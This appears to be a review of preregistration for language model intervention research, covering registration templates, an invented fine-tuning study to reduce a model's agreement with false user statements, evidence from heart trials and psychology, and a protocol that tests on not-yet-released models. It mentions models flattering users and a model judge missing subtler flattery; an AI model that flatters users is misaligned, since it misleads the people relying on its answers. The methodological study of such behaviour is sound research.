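The analysis field should name one statistical test for the primary outcome, the significance level and any correction for further comparisons. The plan should commit to one option rather than list several. In Hofman and colleagues' sample answers, the entry for measures lists several alternatives separated by "OR". They probably mean the reader to pick one, but several of the six doctoral students who tried the form needed reminding to choose.

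The plan should also state how many items the researcher will use and when data collection will end. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend justifying the number of items with a power analysis, which estimates the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A researcher who wants to check the results partway through should register the number of checks and a stricter significance level for each.

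If the study includes robustness checks, Vaccaro requires a full list of the variants in advance and a result for every one.

### What the templates add and omit

No template covers everything that a fine-tuning study needs.

| Template | What it adds | Gaps when the intervention changes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Outcome as a formula over valid answers; rules for choosing and discarding models | No fields for training data, training seeds or a judge |
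| van Miltenburg and colleagues | Software, hardware, data splits, familiarity with the data | No questions about training seeds, prompts, refusals or model judges |
| Hofman and colleagues | Two dates; training seeds and settings; computing budget; baselines; access to test data | No fields for prompts, refusals, judges, the statistical test or sample size |
| Vaccaro | Verbatim prompts; exact versions; judge; pilot history; staged rules | Her description mentions no training data or training seeds |
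| Carro and colleagues | Purpose, risks and contingencies; details of each run; deviations; final report | Identifies the model as base or fine-tuned, but has no fields for training seeds or settings |

The two-part form by Hofman and colleagues is the best starting point for interventions that change weights. A researcher could add the outcome and exclusion fields from Thomas and colleagues and the prompt, judge and pilot fields from Vaccaro. The rule for choosing a checkpoint would need its own field, since none of the templates highlights it. The task lists by Carro and colleagues are more useful for running the study than for fixing its details in advance. They mention full prompts only among the appendices of the final report, which is too late to constrain how the study is run.

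The most distinctive part of the template from Thomas and colleagues is the field for a model that does not exist yet. They recommend naming the eligible model families and setting thresholds that anyone can check, such as a price per token or a minimum benchmark score. Their own study excluded models labeled "mini", "lite", "nano" or "small", which is an easy rule to apply, but it also described the eligible models as "mid-tier", which is hard to apply.

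A fine-tuning researcher could adapt this by registering a training recipe and applying it to the next eligible model with downloadable weights. This would require at least one more training run. The new model might need a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), so the plan would have to include a rule for setting it.

For studies that give people access to a model, the original AsPredicted form is often a better choice, because it was designed for experiments that assign human participants to conditions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol fits such studies less well, and that it does not suit purely exploratory work or evaluations on very short timelines.

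### The design record

Carro and colleagues come closest to fully describing a design record. They ask evaluators to save the model version, configuration, time and error messages with the outputs, to document every change that follows a pilot, and to explain departures from the plan in the final report. At a minimum, they want one registration before data collection and another at the end. They also suggest keeping the documents under version control, which preserves each dated version of a file.

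The record should begin with the pilots, including those run before registration. Vaccaro asks how many prompt versions the researcher tried, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. It is easy to make small mistakes in this history. Thomas and colleagues registered their study on 25 March 2026 with a list of the models from their pilot. Their paper includes GPT 5.4 among the earlier models, although it was not on that list. They explain in a footnote that the model came out shortly before they registered, that they added it for completeness, and that it does not affect the confirmatory analysis.

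A second part of the record shows which data the researcher had seen, and when. Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish the test questions, the model's outputs and the human judgments of those outputs. They consider well-known test questions acceptable if the outputs and scores do not exist yet when the study is registered. They also ask how familiar the researcher is with the data and how much other people's work on it has influenced the hypotheses. For fine-tuning, I would be stricter than they are about the test questions.

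 A researcher who has read them may write training examples that resemble them, even without meaning to.

The design record should also include failed runs. If the researcher opens an entry when each run starts, runs that crash or give disappointing results stay in the record, and readers can count the attempts. Each entry should note why the run stopped and whether anyone looked at partial results.

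The researcher should also date each decision and note what information was available at the time. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to revise the analysis plan, and even the rules for excluding data, after a first look at the results if they document why. This documentation makes the change visible, but the revised analysis is exploratory, and the record should label it that way.

A record of deviations from the plan should give the reason for each one. Hofman and colleagues illustrate their form with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Their sample entry for changes to the plan reports that the researcher dropped sex and age as features but does not explain why. A reader would want the reason, because women and children had priority for the lifeboats.

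Researchers can avoid some deviations by registering staged rules of the form "if the pilot shows X, do Y". In Vaccaro's example, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and takes harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. The researcher must write the rule before seeing the pilot results, so that following it is part of the plan.

### An invented example: the sample size

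Suppose a researcher, KM, wants to fine-tune a model to agree less often with users' false statements. The original model agrees with about 30% of them, and KM hopes to reduce this to 20%.

Suppose each model gets its own n prompts. The standard error of the difference between the two rates, which measures how much chance typically moves it, is

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / n] = √(0.37 / n).

For significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. KM wants an 80% chance of passing that point, which requires the true difference to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true difference of 0.10 must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

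n = 2.80² × 0.37 / 0.10² ≈ 290.

With 100 prompts per model, the chance of detecting the improvement would be only about 38%. If the true reduction were from 30% to 25%, KM would need about 1,250 prompts per model.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If KM wrote 58 false statements and worded each one five ways, the 290 prompts would provide much less information than 290 independent ones, because a model that agrees with one wording probably agrees with the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same statement, KM would need three times as many prompts, or about 870 per model.

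Putting the same prompts to both models is often more efficient, but it calls for a test that compares the answers in pairs. If the fine-tuned model corrected 14% of the statements that the original accepted wrongly

(as a share of all prompts) and newly accepted another 4%, about 140 prompts would be enough. KM cannot know those shares in advance and keeps to separate prompts.

### The completed fields

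KM registers the first part of the plan on 2 March, before training. The model names are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The fine-tuned model agrees with a smaller share of false user statements than the original. Expected rates: 20% and 30%. |
| Original model | Larch-8B, with the hash of its weight file; no quantization. |
| Training | 4,000 synthetic conversations in which the assistant corrects a false statement (file attached); 600 steps; learning rate 0.00001; seeds 11, 12 and 13. The main test uses the final checkpoint from seed 11. |
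| Baseline | Larch-8B without fine-tuning, with the same prompts, settings and limits. |
| Prompt | "I'm fairly sure that [statement]. Can you tell me more about it?" No system message. |
| Decoding and budget | Temperature 0; one answer per prompt; at most 150 tokens; no tools. |
| Test items | 600 false statements, chosen at random from 2,000 that two colleagues wrote from an encyclopedia; 300 assigned at random to each model. No statement shares a subject with a training conversation. |
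| Primary outcome | Answers marked "agrees" ÷ all valid answers. An answer is valid if the judge marks it "agrees", "disagrees" or "refuses". |
| Judge | Alder-2, version of 14 January; full prompt attached. It must match human labels on at least 95 of 100 pilot answers from each model. |
| Refusals | Valid, and not counted as agreement. If the refusal rate rises by more than 5 percentage points, KM will not claim success. |
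| Unparsable answers | Rerun once with the same settings, then drop. No verdict if either model loses more than 3% of its answers. |
| Statistical test | Two-sided comparison of two proportions at the 5% level, with a 95% confidence interval. |
| Sample size and stopping | 300 prompts per model, which leaves 291 after a 3% loss. KM runs all of them and looks at no results until the judge has scored every answer. |
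| Evidence against the claim | A significant rise in agreement, or a confidence interval that excludes a fall of 10 percentage points. An interval that includes both zero and a fall of 10 points is inconclusive. |
| Secondary outcome | Agreement with 300 true statements, put to both models. If it falls by more than 5 points, KM will report that the model has become less agreeable in general. |
| Pilot history | Four wordings of the prompt, each tried on the original model with 40 other statements. KM kept the wording with the highest agreement rate, 12 out of 40. |
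| Staged rule | If more than 5% of pilot answers reach the token limit, raise it to 300 for both models. |

The pilot history shows that KM chose the wording that produced the most agreement, so the estimate of 30% is probably somewhat high.

KM registers the second part on 16 March, after training but before testing. In it, KM gives the hash of the checkpoint from seed 11, confirms that no test answers exist yet, and notes one problem with the training runs.

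### Three entries from the log

The first entry, from 5 March at 14:10, records a pilot:

> KM ran the original model on 100 pilot statements, none of them in the test set. Thirteen answers reached the 150-token limit, so under the staged rule the limit is now 300 tokens for both models. KM reran all 100 statements, and every answer finished. The judge marked 31 as agreeing.

An outsider could check that the staged rule was in the registered plan, count the unfinished answers in the saved files, and confirm that both models later ran with the new limit.

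The second entry, from 13 March at 09:30, records a blocker:

> The training run with seed 13 stopped at step 410 of 600 when the machine rental ended. The provider has no other machine free before 1 April. Seeds 11 and 12 finished, so the main test can go ahead. Two runs are too few to estimate how much the seed matters. KM kept the unfinished checkpoint and has not tested it.

The training log should end at step 410, and the rental invoice should show the same date. An outsider would have more trouble confirming that KM never tested the unfinished checkpoint.

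The third entry, from 17 March at 11:05, records a deviation. Here it stands beside a vaguer version that KM might have written in a hurry:

| Vague | Precise |
|---|---|
| Updated the judge model because of availability issues. This should not affect the results. | The provider withdrew the registered version of Alder-2 on 16 March. KM switched to the version of 2 March and kept the same prompt. The new version matched the human labels on 97 of 100 pilot answers from the original model and 95 of 100 from the fine-tuned model. The old version matched 97 of each. KM had not generated any test answers at the time of the switch, and tried no other judge. |

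An outsider reading the vague entry could confirm only that the paper's judge differs from the planned one. The entry would not rule out that KM switched after seeing disappointing scores, or tried five judges and kept the most favorable.

With the precise entry, an outsider could look up the provider's withdrawal notice. If KM publishes the pilot answers and human labels, the outsider could also run the new judge on the answers and count how often it matches the labels. The outsider could then check whether the judge's five errors on the fine-tuned model's answers tend to hide agreement. The saved test answers should all date from after 11:05 on 17 March, although KM controls those files and could have deleted earlier ones. KM's claim to have tried no other judge is the hardest to verify, but the provider's billing records might contradict it.

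## Does preregistration reduce false findings, and does it suit research that can be rerun in minutes?

A plan as detailed as KM's takes days to write, while the test itself might run in an afternoon. The effort is worthwhile only if registration makes findings more reliable. Medicine and psychology have used registration the longest, and in most comparisons from those fields, registered studies have fewer positive results, though it is harder to show that registration is the reason.

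### Heart trials before and after the registry

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government agency, funded each one at more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onward.

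All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, registered their trials before publishing the results. Kaplan and Irvin think this is the most likely explanation for the drop in successful trials, because registration required researchers to name a primary outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, they could have claimed success in 48% to 56% of the later trials, close to the 57% in the earlier period. The range depends on whether the twelve include the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome. Seven of the 30 earlier papers named no primary outcome, which would have made such switching easy, but nobody knows how often it happened.

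Other things that changed around 2000, when registration was introduced, could also explain the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin checked several possibilities. The later trials did not test drugs against tougher alternatives, since 64% of them used a placebo for comparison, against 60% of the earlier ones. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, and many failed trials would have to be missing from the earlier period. But regulators had been approving fewer new heart drugs since about 1998, so the later trials may have tested less promising treatments. Standard care also improved over these decades, which left less for a new drug to add.

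Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Those researchers cannot have registered there before they began, although registering before publication could still have limited what they reported. Results can also become less favorable as evidence on a treatment accumulates. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that small trials published after a very large one tended to have less favorable results than those published before it.

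### Comparisons in psychology

Psychologists can compare registered and unregistered studies from the same years, so that changes over time don't distort the comparison. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may come from the early peer review and the promise of publication rather than the fixed plan. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

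Schäfer and Schwarz, and separately Toth and colleagues, included ordinary preregistered studies as well as registered reports, and found smaller gaps. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measures to psychological traits, also found a smaller gap, although only 26 of its 515 studies mentioned a preregistration. The review counted a study as positive if any association was significant, which is an easier test to pass.

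| Share of positive results | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | 81% | 97% |

The most carefully matched comparison, however, found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking or HARKing. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired each of 193 preregistered psychology studies with an unregistered study from the same year that cited many of the same sources. The preregistered studies had earned either a journal's preregistration badge or a $1,000 prize for publishing a preregistered study. The comparison left out registered reports to isolate ordinary preregistration. The researchers expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller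 effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis.

Vaccaro cites van den Akker and colleagues, Scheel and colleagues, and Schäfer and Schwarz for the claim that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. She dates the van den Akker study to 2024 but appears to mean the one discussed here, which does not support her claim. Schäfer and Schwarz do find smaller effects, with a median of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in the rest. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* reports no clear difference, but its sample contained only seven preregistered studies.

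### Why these comparisons cannot settle the cause

The result from van den Akker and colleagues is compatible with preregistration reducing false findings, because two groups of studies can have the same share of positive results even if far more of those results are false in one group. Suppose that half of the hypotheses in each group are true. Unregistered studies, with small samples, detect 50% of the true effects, and flexible analysis gives them a positive result for 30% of the false hypotheses. In total, 40% of their hypotheses get a positive result, and 37.5% of those results are false. Registered studies, with larger samples, detect 75% of the true effects and get a positive result for 5% of the false hypotheses. Their total is also 40%, but only 6.25% of their positive results are false. Van den Akker and colleagues did find larger samples in the registered group, so something like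 this could have happened.

Their counting method could also have hidden a difference. For registered studies, they looked in the paper for a result that matched each planned hypothesis and left out hypotheses without one, so a failed test that researchers did not report was not counted as a failure. Both groups also included only published studies, so any failures that never reached a journal are missing.

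Other biases can make registration look more effective than it is. Researchers who choose to register may be more careful, and might have reported fewer false findings even without registering. Matching studies by topic and year does not remove this difference. None of the researchers who made these comparisons isolated the effect of registration, which would require assigning teams at random to register or not and following every study to the end, whether or not it was published.

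It would also help to know which findings are false. Parapsychology comes close to meeting this condition, since most scientists doubt that telepathy and similar effects exist and would regard nearly any significant result as an error. Parapsychologists tried an early version of registered reports long before mainstream psychologists did. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that these contained fewer significant results than traditional articles in the field. However, researchers chose whether to use the format, so the difference may partly reflect who chose it.

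### Machine learning researchers try registration

Preregistration can only help researchers who understand what it asks. Hofman and colleagues tested their two-part form on six doctoral students in machine learning, each in a 90-minute video session. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. They could look at the data beforehand, but with the outcomes shuffled to hide which predictors worked. They received the test data only after completing both parts of the form.

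The form changed what some students did. One student registered a plan to replace missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the mean because of the plan. Another wanted to register two versions of the problem, predicting either a category or a number, but settled on one. Hofman and colleagues think that several students would otherwise have tried both versions and picked one based on the training results.

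The interviews afterward were less encouraging. Hofman and colleagues asked the students what they would do if the model scored worse on the test data than they had expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described changes that would reuse the test data, such as shrinking the model or trying new combinations of predictors. Unless they reported every attempt, the final score would be too high. After an hour of using the registration, two of the students still thought they should be able to keep updating it as they went.

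Five of the six student volunteers saw benefits in registration, and four said it could reduce the machine learning equivalent of p-hacking. They also worried about the extra time, the loss of creativity and the difficulty of checking whether anyone had followed a plan. One suggested logging every step of data preparation and training with a time stamp. A sample of six volunteers from one university can reveal misunderstandings but can't show how common they are. Because the students were talking to the form's designers, they may have been more polite about it.

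Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, invited preregistered papers in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues explain that the organizers meant registered reports, which are harder to arrange than ordinary preregistration because they depend on finding qualified reviewers.

The workshops do not seem to have changed the field much. In a footnote to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) say they had the impression that neither the 2021 workshop nor a similar one at a 2019 computer vision conference had yet led to publications or new habits, although the 2021 website promised papers. Their impression was not based on a search and does not cover the 2020 workshop. But in December 2023, Hofman and colleagues still regarded declaring a plan in advance as uncommon in predictive modeling.

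### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Psychologists can register a study before they have any data because the participants have not answered yet. A language model is available at any time, so a researcher can find out how it answers before registering a plan. Thomas and colleagues try to restore the missing barrier by using a model that nobody can query yet. Their protocol has four steps:

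1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as many tries as needed.
2. The researcher registers the finished procedure, along with a rule for deciding which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits until a provider releases an eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result. If too many of its answers are invalid, the procedure moves on to the next eligible model.

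The idea depends on the observation that a prompt tuned to push one model toward a particular answer often fails to push the next model. A real effect should appear in the new model too.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on the two tasks with no true effect described earlier, the 2020 peer reviews and the food diaries. They ran eleven configurations on each of 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen of the models came out before the study was registered and six afterward. Some configurations used neutral wording, while others nudged the model, for example by describing the diet intervention as promising. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect in one model, they checked whether it did so in the next model released.

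In the review task, 17 of 23 false effects (74%) did not carry over, and neither did 32 of 44 (73%) in the diet task. For the registered part of the study, Thomas and colleagues used the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days after they registered. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect in the preceding model, six did not produce one in Grok 4.20.

That earlier model was GPT 5.4, the one missing from their registered list. Including it does not seem to have made the result look better. Replacing it with GPT 5.3 Chat, released two days earlier, gives five false effects to check, and none of them carries over.

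The protocol also has to detect real effects, since a test that rejected everything would prevent every false finding. Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the second day had fewer calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. Effects found in one model reappeared in the next about as often as they did when the researchers retested the original model.

### How much of the protection is luck?

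The 73% figure for the diet task looks less impressive compared with chance. A model guessing at random reaches the registered threshold of 53% about 31% of the time. So if a configuration reached the threshold by luck, another model guessing at random would miss it about 69% of the time.

A similar check can be made with their own results, without assuming that models guess. In the diet task, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) crossed the threshold. If each model's result were independent of the previous model's, about 76% of the false effects would have failed to carry over, and the actual figure was 73%. The registered run has the same weakness. Five of its six false effects from the diet task did not recur, but independent random guesses would produce at least five such failures about 40% of the time.

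The diet task therefore gives little reason to think that the researchers had found prompts that biased one model but not the next. Many of the 44 false effects were probably luck. The protocol would still have stopped most of them, because it allows only one attempt on a new model. But registering one attempt on new food diaries would have given similar protection against luck, without waiting for a new model to be released.

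A stricter threshold would reduce false findings. At 59%, the conventional cutoff for 100 pairs, random guessing produces a false effect about 4% of the time. Two of the 184 results reached that cutoff, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and neither carried over.

The review task is more informative because false effects were rarer. Only 23 of 197 usable results (12%) showed one, so if results were unrelated across models, about 88% of false effects would have failed to carry over from one model to the next. The actual figure was 74%. Some configurations seem to have misled several models in a row. When shown ten reviews at once, Gemini 3 Flash Preview labeled 3% of them as AI-written, and the next two models released, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled 3% and 13%. The protocol is supposed to catch this kind of persistent bias, but it failed twice in a row here.

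The 74% rate of protection in the review task comes from only 23 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 54% and 88%. A researcher who registers the most promising configuration can also get somewhat more false effects through the confirmatory test than one who picks at random. Thomas and colleagues tried two such strategies, and at least 60% of the false effects still failed to carry over. Within a single provider's models, the figure was at least 50%, though from very few cases. Even at 74%, about a quarter of false findings would survive the confirmatory test, far more than the 5% that researchers usually accept.

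Waiting for the next model adds a modest delay. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 days. These figures assume the study accepts models from all four providers, and the wait would be longer if it accepted models from only one.

### Interventions tied to one model

Prompts suit the protocol best, because a researcher can send the same text to any new model. Fine-tuning, steering and unlearning are harder, because the researcher has to wait for a model with downloadable weights and repeat the intervention on it. Thomas and colleagues accessed all their models through an online service, so their results do not cover these interventions.

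A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the original improvement may have been false, or the method may work on the old model but not on the new one. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, the better tuning method differed even between two sizes of the same model.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A researcher who recommends a training method for general use should worry if it fails on the next model, whatever the reason. But a company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release flatters users less than the old one cannot find out by testing some other model. It could instead freeze the finished model and have someone write new test questions afterward. These would expose a lucky result, but they would not help if the judge consistently missed the new model's subtler flattery.

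In that case, the researcher could apply the next-model rule to the judge, committing in the plan to score the saved answers with the first eligible model released after registration. Thomas and colleagues recommend their protocol for studies with model judges, although neither of their tasks involved judging another model's output.

Ordinary preregistration is enough for studies that give people access to a model, as it is for any other experiment with people, because the participants have not yet done the work when the study is registered.

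### Cheap experiments and secret pilots

In a 2023 paper that Vaccaro quotes, Horton, Filippas and Manning argue that registration suits traditional experiments because they are expensive. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they find it "hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that something else has to limit how many versions a researcher tries if cost no longer does. She points to meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies. Reanalyzing those studies costs almost nothing, yet researchers widely endorse registering meta-analyses in advance, on a registry called PROSPERO, because there are many ways to select and combine the results.

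Vaccaro is right that registration is more necessary when experiments are easy to rerun, but it is also easier to fake. A researcher can try a hundred prompts in a morning, register the best one, and then run it again as if for the first time. In her template, researchers report their pilot history and confirm that they have not started collecting data. She accepts that some will lie, but argues that making a false statement on the record is riskier for them than saying nothing.

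Søgaard and colleagues raise a similar problem in a dialogue between an advocate of registration and a skeptic. The skeptic imagines Hippocrates examining ten soldiers with brain injuries, noticing which of his two ideas fits them, and registering only that one. The advocate suggests registering before collecting the data. The skeptic replies that most language research reuses existing datasets, so each dataset could support only one registered study.

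The next-model protocol is a better answer, because secret piloting on current models cannot reveal exactly how an unreleased one will respond. It does not stop people from piloting on a model they can use before its release, as the provider's staff and outside testers can. An eligibility rule could exclude any model the researcher has had early access to.

Someone could also register several plans in private and publish only the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks nearly identical registrations and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes every registration public. They also consider a researcher who skips registration and waits for a newer model. The researcher could then search again, and four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues' registration still gave a false effect with at least one configuration.

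### Exploration, flag-planting and null results

Much of the skeptic's case in Søgaard and colleagues concerns research without a clear hypothesis, such as a 2019 study of a multilingual model by Pires and colleagues. They found that the model could transfer what it had learned from one language to another, most successfully between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have predicted everything that turned out to be interesting. The advocate replies that such work is exploratory and need not be registered. The skeptic says that if reviewers come to trust registered studies more, supervisors will steer students away from exploration, a change the advocate would welcome.

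Vaccaro takes the milder position that researchers can report a surprising result as exploratory and then register a new study to confirm it. This is easier when experiments are quick and cheap. A psychologist may need months and a new grant for the second study, but a language model researcher can often run it within a week.

Søgaard and colleagues also worry about flag-planting, or rushing to claim an idea. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had hoped in 2021 that registration would reduce it, since researchers with an accepted plan would not need to hurry. The skeptic thinks it could get worse, because writing a plan takes less work than running a study. Someone could register an idea, discourage others from pursuing it, and never finish the study. Keeping plans private until publication would prevent this, but then two teams could unknowingly do the same work.

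The dispute over publication bias is about what a null result means. Skeptics argue that a researcher needs only one setting in which a technique works to show that it helps, but would have to try every setting to show that it does not. On this view, journals publish few null results because most of them prove little, and preregistration will not change that.

The argument is sound for broad claims such as "fine-tuning cannot reduce sycophancy", but it has less force against a specific plan. KM's test can show that one training recipe, applied to one model, did not reduce agreement by ten percentage points. That conclusion is narrow but useful to anyone considering the recipe. The advocate is also right on the main point that reviewers who judge a plan before there are any results cannot mark it down for disappointing results.

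The skeptic suspects that registration may even increase p-hacking, because a researcher who has publicly predicted success will be keener to find it. Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on this. Registering a primary outcome would at least limit the opportunities for p-hacking, provided that readers compare the paper with the plan.

As a compromise, they propose requiring registration only for confirmatory studies where a false finding could do serious harm, such as tests of medical or legal decision systems. Stricter checks prevent some false findings but also discourage risky ideas that might be right. They argue that in most language research, a mistake wastes some computing and working time, and others soon correct it.

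van Miltenburg, in *Resource papers as registered reports*, accepts that mistakes in language research usually cost less than mistakes in medicine, but thinks they still cost too much. A badly designed study wastes the time of researchers, volunteers and paid annotators as well as computing, and reviewers who see it only at the end cannot get any of that back. He does not answer the other objections in detail. Instead, he suggests that one journal, the *Northern European Journal of Language Technology*, try registered reports for papers that present new datasets. Reviewers would comment on the plan before anyone collected data, perhaps after a small pilot. He describes this as more modest than the 2021 proposal, which covered nearly every kind of paper, and as a way to find out whether the format works.

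The compromise from Søgaard and colleagues would still require a registered plan for many language model interventions. If a developer wrongly believes that unlearning has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, the mistake may do far more harm than wasting computing time. The same standard would not require a registered plan for testing a new prompt for a trivia game.

### One specification among thousands

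Even an honest plan commits the researcher to only one of thousands of defensible specifications. Vaccaro acknowledges this objection as a limitation. A registered result for one prompt and one model provides little evidence about other prompts and models, even if the researcher followed the plan carefully.

Her solution is to register a set of specifications and a rule for combining them. Suppose a researcher lists three models, five prompts and two ways of scoring refusals, which gives 30 specifications. The researcher could commit to accepting the claim only if the median improvement is at least five percentage points and no specification shows a significant decline. Low cost is an advantage here, because running all 30 at a dollar each would cost $30, while few psychologists could afford to repeat an experiment 30 times.

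Thomas and colleagues are skeptical of robustness checks in general, because researchers can choose checks that support their conclusions. Registering the full list prevents them from making that choice after seeing the study's results. They can still write a list that favors the intervention, for example by including only models on which it did well in the pilot, but readers can see the list and ask why a well-known model is missing. The conclusion also applies only to specifications like the ones tested.

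Registration does not require a significance test either. Vaccaro notes that researchers can register an estimate with its margin of error, or a measure of how well a model predicts new cases. The choices that can distort a p-value can distort these too.

### A registry for AI safety

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a short online post, describes a registry for plans of AI safety experiments, linked to a journal that welcomes negative results. The journal would guarantee publication to researchers whose plans it accepted. Other researchers could then avoid repeating failed experiments. The writer also imagines automated researchers reading thousands of small null results, more than any person could, to help predict how AI systems will behave.

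Most of the post is about the drawbacks. A failed experiment is informative only if the researcher was competent, so someone would have to review the work, and the best reviewers may have better uses for their time. Some safety research is private and would never enter the registry. Researchers might also commit to publishing a result that turns out to be dangerous, and if they withdrew it, the gap could itself reveal something. The writer doubts a related worry, that leaving out dangerous topics would show novices where to look, because the same reasoning would be an argument against any clear overview of the field.

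The most practical objection is the time required. Running another experiment on a language model may take minutes, but writing up a failure can take days, and few researchers will do it for a journal their colleagues don't respect. The writer concludes that the full scheme is probably not a good idea, and suggests small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from senior researchers. Either could be tried without building a registry, but neither would reveal how many experiments went unreported. A registry could reveal this if researchers entered their plans before running the experiments.

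## What have preregistered studies of language model interventions reported?

Three preregistered studies from 2026 tested different language model interventions. Xu and Chen changed the harness around several models. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, changed the layout of a prompt. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave beginners in a biology laboratory access to language models. All three papers are preprints that have not been peer reviewed. Neither Panossian nor Hong and colleagues found support for their main hypothesis, and all three projects departed from their registered plans at some point.

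### A gain that survived replication

Xu and Chen's project grew out of an automatic search for better harnesses around Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity, a small model tuned on data about ageing. The search made a change, scored it, and kept it if the score rose. In the starting setup, the model's reasoning and answer shared a small token limit. One change the search kept, which Xu and Chen call a rescue, was to ask the question again whenever the model had used nearly all its tokens, this time telling it to answer without reasoning. The gain held up on a second batch of questions.

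Later audits found that the rescue had not improved the model's answers. In a corrected rerun of the starting setup on 556 questions, the scorer could not extract an answer from any response, so it marked them all wrong. The rescue had raised the score by producing readable answers to questions like these. Switching the reasoning off from the start scored about as well with less than half the tokens, but the search had not included that option. The software had also been sending the model the correct answer with each question.

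Replication did not reveal this error because the software included the answers with the second batch of questions too. Xu and Chen found it partly by comparing the number of tokens in each request with the expected number, since a leaked answer makes the request slightly too long.

Registering the search in advance would probably not have exposed the error either, because the plan would have described the request the researchers thought they were sending.

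### Readable answers and better answers

Xu and Chen then wrote four plans and froze each one before any model had answered that study's replication or test questions. The first two studies measured how much of a gain comes from answers becoming readable. They compared capped thinking, where the model had 512 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, with thinking off, where it answered directly in up to 1,500 tokens. Four models each answered three sets of questions, on ageing and health, general knowledge, and school mathematics, for a total of 12 comparisons.

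The gain from switching thinking off is the sum of three parts:

gain = V + B + L.

V comes from questions that have a readable answer only with thinking off. B is the change on questions with a readable answer in both settings. L is the loss on questions with a readable answer only under the cap. Questions without a readable answer in either setting add nothing, because both settings score zero on them.

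For example, SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, gained 10.8 percentage points on the mathematics questions when thinking was off. V was +19.7, B was −3.6 and L was −5.3. On questions the model answered readably in both settings, switching thinking off made its answers slightly worse.

The plans credited a gain to readability only if the gain was clearly above zero and V exceeded 80% of V + B by more than chance could explain. Turning thinking off beat capping it in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and all seven also met the 80% condition. In at least three of the seven, the result was almost certain in advance because the cap left so few readable answers. Under the cap, Qwen3-14B gave a readable answer to only 0.1% of the ageing questions.

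Turning thinking off produced no clear gain in the other five comparisons. The tuned 1.7B model nearly always finished within the cap, so it had few unfinished answers to recover. On the mathematics questions, two models lost 24 and 29 points with thinking off. V was still more than 80% of V + B in both cases, because B was large and negative. Without the first condition, Xu and Chen would have had to explain a gain in these two cases, although both models did worse.

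The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the thinking-off setting also allowed nearly three times as many tokens. In the first two studies, 43 of the 44 registered comparisons of settings produced the same verdict on a separate set of replication questions as on the test questions. Xu and Chen argue that this agreement makes luck an unlikely explanation for the results but does not rule out a software error.

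### Putting the faults back

They tested that argument by putting six faults from the earlier project into a clean pipeline, one at a time. They counted a fault's distortion as reproduced if the fault moved the reported score by more than five points in the same direction on each of two batches of questions, and the two effects were within five points of each other.

This happened in 9 of the 20 evaluable combinations of fault and model. Seven of the nine provide little information, because the design largely fixed the size of the distortion. For instance, one fault made the scorer count every unreadable answer as an "A". This raises the score by exactly the share of questions where the model's answer was unreadable and the correct answer was "A", and that share is bound to be similar in two random batches.

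The other two successes are more informative because both involved a fault that changed the answer key. For Qwen3-14B, the fault changed the key for about 20% of the questions and lowered measured accuracy by 9.7 points on the first batch and 9.0 on the second. The two drops were similar, so a researcher who relied on agreement between the batches would have accepted a wrong score.

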